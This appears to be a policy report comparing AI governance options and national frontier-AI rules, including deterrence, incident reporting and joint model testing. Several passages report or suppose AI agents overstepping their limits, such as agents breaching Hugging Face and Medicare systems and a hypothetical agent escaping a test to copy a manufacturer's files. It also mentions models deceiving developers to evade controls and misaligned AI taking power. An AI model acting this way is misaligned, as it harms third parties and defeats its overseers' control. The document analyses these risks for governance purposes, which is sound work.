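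This position assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who that is, and that some other state is racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, an agreement that another state breaks is worse than no agreement. The fear that another state will cheat is probably greater in a democracy, where journalists, courts and whistleblowers make it hard for the government to cheat in return.

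Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the racers' view with a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the numbers help show what inspection would add. If one state breaks an agreement to hold back and the other notices in time, both return to racing and get 2 each. If the other does not notice, the cheater gets 4. With a probability *d* of detection, the cheater can expect 4 − 2*d*, compared with 3 for keeping its word, so it gains from cheating only if *d* is below one half.

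That is a fairly low bar, but inspection only deters a government that makes this calculation. If a rival cheats anyway, the state that complied can expect a payoff of 2*d*. Unless detection is certain, this is less than the 2 it would have had by racing from the start. Inspection makes cheating less likely but does not fully protect the victim, and how well inspectors could detect cheating is a separate technical question.

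Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race. But they find such certainty implausible, and they argue that a state's own racing makes its opponent more likely to race. They also doubt that the winner would be safe, since it could still face risks such as misaligned AI taking power, a preventive war, or a slow breakdown of institutions under repeated shocks.

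This argument answers those who treat a race as inevitable, but it should not persuade a government to accept a limit it cannot verify. The objection that a rival might cheat is stronger when the honest party gives up more. If China promised to report serious incidents and then hid one, the United States would be hardly worse off, but if both countries agreed to stop training larger models and China secretly continued, the United States could lose enormously.

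### China's refusal of a slowdown

China's government supports global governance but rejects a slowdown, at least on the terms American companies have proposed. When a reporter asked about those proposals on 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day he said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that China supported the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

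Beijing acknowledges the danger. Premier Li Qiang warned in June of "losing control" of technology if governance failed to keep pace, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi Jinping asked at the APEC summit for US-Chinese coordination to keep AI under human control.

The two halves of the Chinese position are consistent if China's worry is about who governs. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly in a "quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. A slowdown agreed today would preserve an American lead, whereas in the UN China has a veto in the Security Council and many partners in the General Assembly. A less charitable reading, which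 could also be true, is that China gives up little by supporting global governance while Washington is sure to block it.

Chinese experts have been more specific than their diplomats. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" but accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful figures with vested interests, should set the pace. Yet he also called for mandatory incident reports and pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. If these views are close to the government's, China might well negotiate about reporting and narrow limits on dangerous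 systems, but persuading it to accept a general limit on the pace of AI development looks much harder.

### Rules that suit the companies already ahead

Gong's remark about vested interests touches on regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *Global Times* accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Kratsios agrees about the effect, if not the motive, and told the New Delhi summit that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents".

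Regulatory capture can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Regulators who lack expertise get it from the largest companies, and the resulting tests tend to fit those companies' products. The fixed costs of compliance also burden small companies more. A hypothetical $10 million audit would take 0.05% of yearly revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, and 20% at one that earns $50 million.

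A common rule that seems neutral could also ban open-weight models without mentioning them. Nobody can monitor all of a model's users or withdraw a faulty model once its weights are public, so a rule that requires developers to do either would effectively prohibit open-weight releases.

Governments can answer the point about costs by exempting models below a capability threshold, since few small companies build anything near the frontier. They can also publish drafts and pay for their own experts. Large companies often benefit from having no rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI argued against some regulations, such as restrictions on using copyrighted material, by saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China. A big developer's support for a rule is therefore a poor guide to the rule's merit.

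The answer is weaker for frontier open-weight models. Their developers could submit them for testing before publication. But if a model proved dangerous, a closed competitor could still offer a similar one behind safeguards, while the open-weight developer could not publish at all. I would not call that capture, but it would have the same effect on the market. Both governments have promoted open models, and poorer countries that fear gatekeeping want them too, so a rule that blocks their publication would need strong evidence of the particular danger.

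### Too much power in one place

Some opponents would object to a world body even if no company influenced it. Kratsios warned in New Delhi that centralisation in the name of safety increases the danger of "tyrannical control". If one organisation could decide who may train a frontier model, whoever controlled it would have power over every economy and army that relied on AI, and people who disagreed with its decisions could not move to another jurisdiction. The danger would be greater if the organisation also held the most capable models. If a state could use AI to dominate others, so could a faction that had taken over an international agency.

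Supporters can reply that power over AI is already concentrated. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and foreign voters have no say over them. Even the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the Security Council against letting any one company or country dominate the technology, according to News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). An international body could also be limited to narrow tasks, such as receiving incident reports or comparing test methods. It would then control no chips or model weights, so it would be of little use to a tyrant.

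The reply seems sufficient for bodies of that kind, but it does not settle the matter for an agency that could license training runs or shut down data centres. Meeting one objection to such an agency strengthens the other, because an agency strong enough to stop a determined cheat is also strong enough to abuse its power. States could divide the powers, for instance by letting inspectors report violations and leaving the response to governments, but then a powerful government could block the response. Anyone who proposes a strong agency should say whether they would rather risk abuse of power or unchecked violations.

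### Rules that go out of date

Rules for AI have to rely on things that regulators can observe, and these may stop indicating how dangerous a model is. If a treaty applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and developers learned to get the same abilities from less, the treaty would miss dangerous models while still burdening harmless ones. Changing a bad treaty would also be harder than repealing a bad national law, because many governments would have to agree. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told the Hong Kong forum that companies themselves may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

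Some scholars think the science is too young to support international institutions. *International AI Institutions* cites Roberts, who points out that almost two decades of multilateral assessments preceded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and that scientists agree less about some AI risks than about climate change. The review also cites Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who point out that climate researchers have rich data, while people who study digital technology often cannot get the data they need. The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI anyway, which shows that governments were willing to start, but not that the evidence is mature enough to support detailed rules.

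A common answer is to keep the duties fixed and let the technical details change. A duty to warn another country about an intrusion does not depend on how the model works or how much compute it used. Numbers and test methods can go into an annex that experts revise. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, for example, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. China has similarly revised its AI safety governance framework, publishing the third version in September with an updated classification of risks.

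This deals with most of the objection, but the easier it is to amend an annex, the more power moves to the committee that amends it, and large developers will want their people on that committee. Waiting would also prolong the lack of data, which is partly a result of having no duty to report. So I find the lack of data a convincing argument against fixed limits on capability, but almost a reason to require reporting.

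### One body or several

Even governments that want common rules may not want a single organisation to run them. Such doubts predate the Trump administration. In April 2024, *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reported on a confidential American paper that questioned the need for new UN institutions on AI. The Biden administration preferred to strengthen existing ones.

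Cihon, Maas and Kemp looked at the history of other international regimes in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They found that one central body has more political weight and avoids duplicated work, but it can be slow and brittle, and it may have to choose between strict rules and broad membership. Some effects depend on the design. For example, when there are several bodies, a state can choose whichever suits it best (forum shopping), which a well-designed central body might prevent. But forum shopping is sometimes useful because it lets states bypass a deadlocked institution.

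They concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They also expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and it has. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance in September 2026 as proceeding at three scales at once, through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow US-Chinese deal on incidents, and the UN's universal processes. Demand for a say is widespread. In that month's General Debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier.

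Several bodies can try different approaches, and small clubs such as the G7 often move faster because their members already agree on much. The counterargument is that some dangers may fall outside every body's remit, and that a small country cannot send experts to every meeting. *International AI Institutions* mentions a compromise in which one institution coordinates the work of many others.

Whether one body or several works best probably depends on the task. Competing teams of testers may catch each other's mistakes, but a government with an urgent warning needs to know whom to call, which is harder with six offices to choose from. The case for several bodies therefore concerns how to organise common rules, and gives little support to having none.

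### Deterrence instead of agreement

People who doubt that any agreement would hold can instead try to deter bids for dominance by making them too risky to attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whereas the Trump administration uses the word for AI in general.

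Hendrycks and colleagues start with a state that rushes to build an AI system powerful enough to dominate its rivals. If the state loses control of the system, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first, by secretly spoiling training runs, launching cyberattacks on data centres or, in the extreme, bombing them. The first state can foresee this, so it has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position and that no treaty is needed to create it.

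They think deterrence needs maintenance, and that states should tell each other which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into them. Deterrence is only one part of their strategy. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and they want states to stay competitive, for instance by making chips domestically.

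The more a state stands to gain from a successful bid, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter it. Let *V* be the value of a successful bid to the state, *C* its loss from a failed one, and *k* the probability that rivals disable the project in time. The bid is worth making if (1 − *k*)*V* is greater than *kC*, so deterrence works only if *k* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *C*). If *V* equals *C*, sabotage has to work at least half the time. If *V* is ten times *C*, it has to work 91% of the time. This is a problem for MAIM, because its supporters believe that *V* is enormous. They can lower the threshold by raising *C*, but that means threatening more than the loss of a training run.

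Escalation is therefore one of the main criticisms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise it and add that states could harden their projects against sabotage. They also count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A state that expects an attack may therefore go ahead with its project anyway, and the attack may not come.

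A second difficulty is knowing when to act. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a bid for AI dominance might look like ordinary internal development at a company, the stage that outsiders see least. A state could act too early and attack a harmless project, or wait until a dangerous one has already succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself lists surveilling rival projects and defining escalation thresholds among its "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution.

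Attribution is also a problem, as it was after the Hugging Face breach. If a runaway agent damaged a Chinese training run, Beijing might mistake it for American sabotage and respond in kind.

Deterrence probably discourages some reckless projects, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that carefully designed deterrence might be better than racing. But it is only a partial alternative to agreement, because rivals would have to discuss thresholds and let each other see into data centres, which negotiators of a common framework would ask for anyway. Deterrence also would not help in a case like the Medicare breach, where no one was seeking dominance and Australia needed earlier notice.

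## How national rules differ

In late 2026 Australia was still considering whether to make AI developers report incidents like the Medicare breach. The European Union and California already require such reports, and New York will from 1 January 2027, but their deadlines and definitions of an incident differ. Shared oversight would have to work alongside these laws. The EU's duties mostly begin when a model reaches the European market, while China's begin when the public can use a service. The US federal government relies mainly on promises from developers.

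### American federal policy

The White House's June 2026 Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up the classified process for identifying frontier models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, based only on their cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

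Developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners", early users whom the government helps to select. Public release may come much later. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing, and that the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is to identify the models it covers. The White House met the leading developers in August about the voluntary framework, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the framework's terms remain private. A foreign regulator therefore can't tell what an American review involved and has little reason to rely on one.

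The White House Accord of 29 September deals more closely with the companies' internal oversight. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass their audits after very different checks. CNA reports that at the December meeting, the companies said they would aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

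A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter explain that regulators or private parties could sue a company for deceptive practices if it breaks a promise, and that the securities regulator could act if a public company misled investors. Customers could also write the Accord's terms into contracts. But a claimant would have to show which promise the company broke, which is difficult while the companies are still writing the standards.

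Incident reporting has a similarly weak basis. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a US federal task force, told AI companies in October to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). No federal statute requires frontier developers in general to do so.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December, but two bipartisan bills from July show what one might contain.

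The FRONTIER Act would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviewers, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The June draft it came from was more specific, requiring audits every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

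The main dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. The original bill would have stopped states from adding requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the other sponsor, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes. Trahan's outline would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

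The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a frontier system. Developers would have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and systems that outsiders cannot yet use. Both exclusions would probably have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. The bill also applies only to operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that could exempt a new model for its first year, when its dangers are least familiar.

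Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to push for safety rules for frontier AI, but considers the scope and timing uncertain under a divided government.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. When these developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk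 assessments, but the state does not prescribe the tests.

California's rules are unusual in covering developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

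The definition of such an incident is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It can also cover a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Trahan's office told Saxena that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bring all three states' laws under federal control.

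### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. They must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. Finally, it must protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

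A voluntary code of practice fills in the details and gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model, normally by the day of release. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They also use outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

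Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal and impose fines. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. This year the EU agreed to postpone its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, by 16 months, but it did not postpone the duties on model developers.

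The EU's AI Act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market. According to its preamble, it also does not cover purely internal use that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model for its own research may therefore have few obligations under the Act beyond the early notification, although lawyers could argue about whether such work is essential to its products.

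### China

China's main rules concern what the public sees. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The national standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern content, such as political speech, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material visibly and in the file's metadata.

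The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. They address real harms but have little to do with cyberattacks or loss of control.

China's generative AI measures do not apply to systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. General cybersecurity law covers some of the gap. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report sufficiently serious incidents, usually within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much shorter than any AI-specific deadline in the West. But the duty falls on whoever operates the affected network, so a developer may not have to report an attack that someone else carries out using its published model.

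### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain has no law specific to frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets some further criteria. The government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate and give guidance but cannot impose penalties.

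The table compares the main rules. New York's column entries describe the law that takes effect in January.

| Jurisdiction | Who is covered | Tests before release | Internal use | Incident reports | Outside audit | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Models the NSA selects for cyber ability; six Accord companies | Voluntary government access, up to 30 days | Companies monitor themselves under the Accord | On request, without a general legal duty | Promised in the Accord | None of its own |
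| California | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need over $500m revenue | Developer chooses, then publishes a summary | Risk summaries, usually every three months | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Not required | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours | Not required | Up to $1m, then up to $3m |
| EU | General-purpose models; more duties over 10²⁵ operations | Required for systemic risk | Largely exempt before marketing | 2 to 15 days under the code | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
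| China | Generative services open to the mainland public | Security assessment, mostly of content | Outside the generative AI rules | Serious network incidents, usually within 4 hours | No general duty | Suspension; fines under other laws |
| UK | No frontier law | Voluntary | No specific rule | No specific rule | Not required | None specific |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations and further criteria | Risk assessment | Not singled out | Response system, without a fixed deadline | Not required | Up to 30m won, after the grace period |
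| Japan | AI businesses generally | None | No specific rule | Cooperation with inquiries | Not required | None |

Maximum fines differ widely. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could owe up to $600 million in the EU, $1 million per violation in California, and roughly $20,000 in South Korea. Developers with several duties to meet at once will probably prioritize the European ones.

### An American model in three markets

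Suppose an American company with $20 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has signed both the Accord and the EU's code. It finishes the model, which is very good at hacking, on 1 February 2027, uses it internally for two months and releases it in the US, the EU and Japan on 1 April. If the rules have not changed, its calendar looks like this:

- During training, or even before, the company can see from its compute budget that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, it has two weeks from that point to notify the Commission.
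- In February it may ask the NSA whether the model qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it wants trusted partners to start on 10 March, it can give the government access from 8 February. It may also skip all of this.
- During February and March its internal team, auditor and board committee should be checking its controls under the Accord. California must receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York has a similar rule. On a three-month schedule, that summary could arrive after the model is already public.
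- By 1 April it must publish its risk summaries for California and New York. For the EU it needs a local representative, technical documentation, instructions for businesses that build on the model, a public summary of the training data and a safety report for the AI Office. Japan requires no filing under its AI law.

Suppose that on 1 March one of the company's agents escapes from a test and copies files from a German manufacturer's server. California and New York would probably not require a report, because the incident caused no injury or catastrophic harm. The EU's duty to report incidents would probably not apply either, because the model is not yet on the market. The company might have duties under its contracts, or under privacy law if the files held personal data. The Super Intelligence Force would want to hear about the incident, but none of the AI laws in the table would clearly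 require the company to tell the manufacturer.

If a customer's agent did the same thing on 1 May and the breach was serious, the EU's code would give the company five days to tell the AI Office, but California might still receive no report. The manufacturer's loss is the same in both cases, which differ only in the model's commercial status.

### A Chinese model with open weights

The next example is a Chinese company with $300 million in revenue that trains a similarly capable model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It also uses the model internally for two months, then launches a chatbot in China and publishes the weights worldwide.

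China's generative AI rules require nothing during those two months. The company must complete the security assessment and registration before opening the chatbot, and it must label the chatbot's output. These duties apply to the service, so publishing the weights alone does not seem to trigger them. An assessment focused on content might also miss the model's hacking ability.

The EU treats a model as being on its market if Europeans can download its weights. The AI Act relaxes some duties for open models, but not for those with systemic risk. A company outside the EU that released such a model would therefore have to notify the Commission, test and document the model, report incidents, and appoint a representative in the EU. If the company ignored these duties and had no European office or revenue, the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine. The Commission could order the model's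 withdrawal, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

The frontier rules in California, New York and South Korea would require nothing from the company, because its training compute is below 10²⁶ operations. Japan would not require a filing. The American executive order offers a voluntary review, but a Chinese company is unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model.

After publication, the company may not learn of incidents at all, because it has no logs from other people's machines. The open-weight model also gets less scrutiny before release than the American one, partly because it was trained with less compute. An equally dangerous American model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would also fall outside the state laws.

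### Duplicated work

The American company has to describe the same tests to the AI Office, California and New York, and after a serious incident it might face deadlines of two days, 72 hours and 15 days for reporting the same facts. Joint testing by AI safety institutes could remove some of this repetition, but the company would still have to file separately.

Industry says the costs are large. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state laws burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example is laws that require websites to verify ages but limit the personal data they may use to do so. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from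 faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions.

That estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, including 131 enacted in 2025, so it has little bearing on frontier developers. The frontier laws resemble each other more closely, and a single well-written safety plan could probably satisfy California, New York and much of the EU's code. Most of the duties in these laws also don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Duplication is a reason to agree on one form and one deadline, but a weak reason to remove the duties.

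### Stages no one sees

In both examples the rules are thinnest during internal use and testing, which is when OpenAI's agents caused the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches.

There are, however, some useful beginnings. California's summaries cover risks from internal use, but only those the developer has assessed as potentially catastrophic. The Accord includes a commitment to monitoring during training, but the reports go to the company's own board. Neither obliges the developer to warn the people whose systems an agent has entered. OpenAI did notify the organisations its agents had affected, although no general law required it to.

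Lawmakers are partly aware of the gap. The rewritten FRONTIER Act would require audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems, one of the most important internal uses. This would improve on the Kill Switch Act, which excludes unreleased systems.

### Relocation and delayed release

Companies may also avoid strict rules by moving or by releasing their products elsewhere first, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. Schruers warned that some services could leave states where compliance is too difficult. Companies have already delayed releases in Europe. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, months after the US and Britain, and in 2024 Meta withheld a multimodal model from Europe, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

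Both cases had more to do with data protection than with the AI Act, whose duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. They show that companies will delay a European release over legal uncertainty, but not that safety tests cause delay. A government with hardly any binding AI rules can also cause delay, as in the June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models.

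A company that wants European customers would gain less by relocating, because the EU's duties apply to any developer that offers its models there, including one that moved from Paris to Dubai. A company could gain more by keeping a model internal for longer. It could use the model to speed up its own research and release a weaker version, with far fewer duties on the stronger one. There is no good evidence that any developer has done this to avoid regulation, and the motive would be hard to establish because there are also commercial reasons to do it.

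### The Brussels effect

Differences between national rules can also shrink without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". A company that needs the European market may follow the EU's rules everywhere if making one product is cheaper than making two. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, sometimes because their own companies already comply.

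Frontier models seem well suited to this. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so if European tests reveal a flaw and the developer fixes it in the model itself, users everywhere benefit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code of practice in 2025.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies can also comply with EU rules in ways that have no effect elsewhere, such as sending a confidential report to the AI Office or switching a feature off for European users. The clearest example of one jurisdiction copying another's frontier rules comes from the United States. The June draft of the federal bill used the same $500 million revenue test as California, and its definition of catastrophic risk used the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage.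 South Korea, like California, set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations instead of the EU's 10²⁵.

California could therefore become the more influential model, at least for rules on transparency and incidents. That depends partly on how Congress handles preemption. If it sets a minimum standard, California can tighten its law and other states can follow, but if it sets a maximum, they will have to wait for Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposes a proposed three-year freeze on state rules. He told the panel Keith covered that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

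## Common standards, tests and incident reports

The American company in the example above has to describe the same tests to three authorities. Governments could end this duplication, and learn more themselves, without setting up an agency or signing a treaty. They would agree on which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, let one country's AI safety institute run the test, accept the result in the other countries, and use one format for incident reports. No form of shared oversight requires less of governments, because each keeps its own laws and decides what to do about a bad result.

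### From a worry to a number

To test whether models can carry out cyberattacks, governments would have to agree on a more specific standard than "good at hacking", such as "can break into a well-defended company network without expert help". They might then build 50 practice networks, set a time and computing budget for each attempt, and call a model dangerous if it succeeds on at least 20% of them. (These numbers are illustrative.) They would have to keep the networks secret so that developers couldn't train models on them, but every institute that runs the test would need a copy.

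One institute, say Britain's, then tests the model, and other countries can use its measurements while making their own decisions. If the British test shows a 15% success rate, Japan can rely on that figure and still treat the model as dangerous because its own limit is 10%. An agreement to accept each other's measurements is much easier to negotiate than one to accept each other's decisions, and it removes most of the duplicated work.

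Governments have not yet agreed on which dangers to measure. The American executive order selects models by cyber ability alone, while the EU's code also covers biological weapons and loss of control. A common test for biological weapons risk would help the EU's AI Office but would not affect which models the American order selects.

It is also unclear who should write the standards. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts about international standards organisations. The experts praised the organisations' reputation, procedures and broad membership, but doubted that they could keep up with AI or settle questions of value. The paper concludes that these organisations should standardise well-established matters and leave the newest technical problems to specialised partners. Even so, a committee accredited by the American National Standards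 Institute began work in June 2026 on standards for managing frontier AI risks, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

AI safety institutes are obvious partners because they have technical staff and a government mandate. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers three ways to group the institutes: the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, the United States and its partners together with China, and all countries. The existing network is closest to the Seoul group.

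### The network of institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that they changed its mandate and name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops "safety" and describes the work fairly, since the network develops testing methods and has no power over any developer.

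The network's members have run three joint exercises, the first in November 2024. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The teams tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of AI graders compared with human graders. An institute that tests only in English could therefore pass a model that is less safe in Telugu, which is a good reason to include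 Kenya and Singapore in the network as well as the larger powers.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with agents. Its tasks covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

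UK AISI said the exercises aimed to "further refine best practices for testing advanced AI systems". They give little evidence about how far two institutes would disagree if a product launch depended on the result. The published participant lists for the second and third exercises include every member except the United States, whose institute has testing agreements with most of the leading developers. China does not belong to the network, so the members have practised together mostly without the two countries that build frontier models.

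### Why one model gets several scores

Two competent teams can test the same model on the same 50 practice networks and report very different results if they allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of breaking into a given network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt per network, it should score about 10%. With 20 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, so it should score about 88%. Both teams would have measured correctly, but the first would report a score well below the 20% threshold and the second a score far above it.

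Test results also depend on the set-up around the model. One team may give it a code editor, a web browser and a program that keeps track of its plan, while the other gives it only a text box. A model given more computing power can reason for longer. Instructions that work well for one model may work poorly for another, and translation changes the instructions further. The teams may also have different versions of the model, one with its safeguards on and one with them off. If the version with safeguards refuses to attack anything, the test hasn't measured its ability to do so. Graders can also disagree about whether a half-finished break-in counts.

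Chance also affects scores. A model with a true success rate of 25% that gets one attempt at each of the 50 networks will score below 20% about one time in six. More tasks or repeated runs would reduce this error, but good practice networks are expensive to build.

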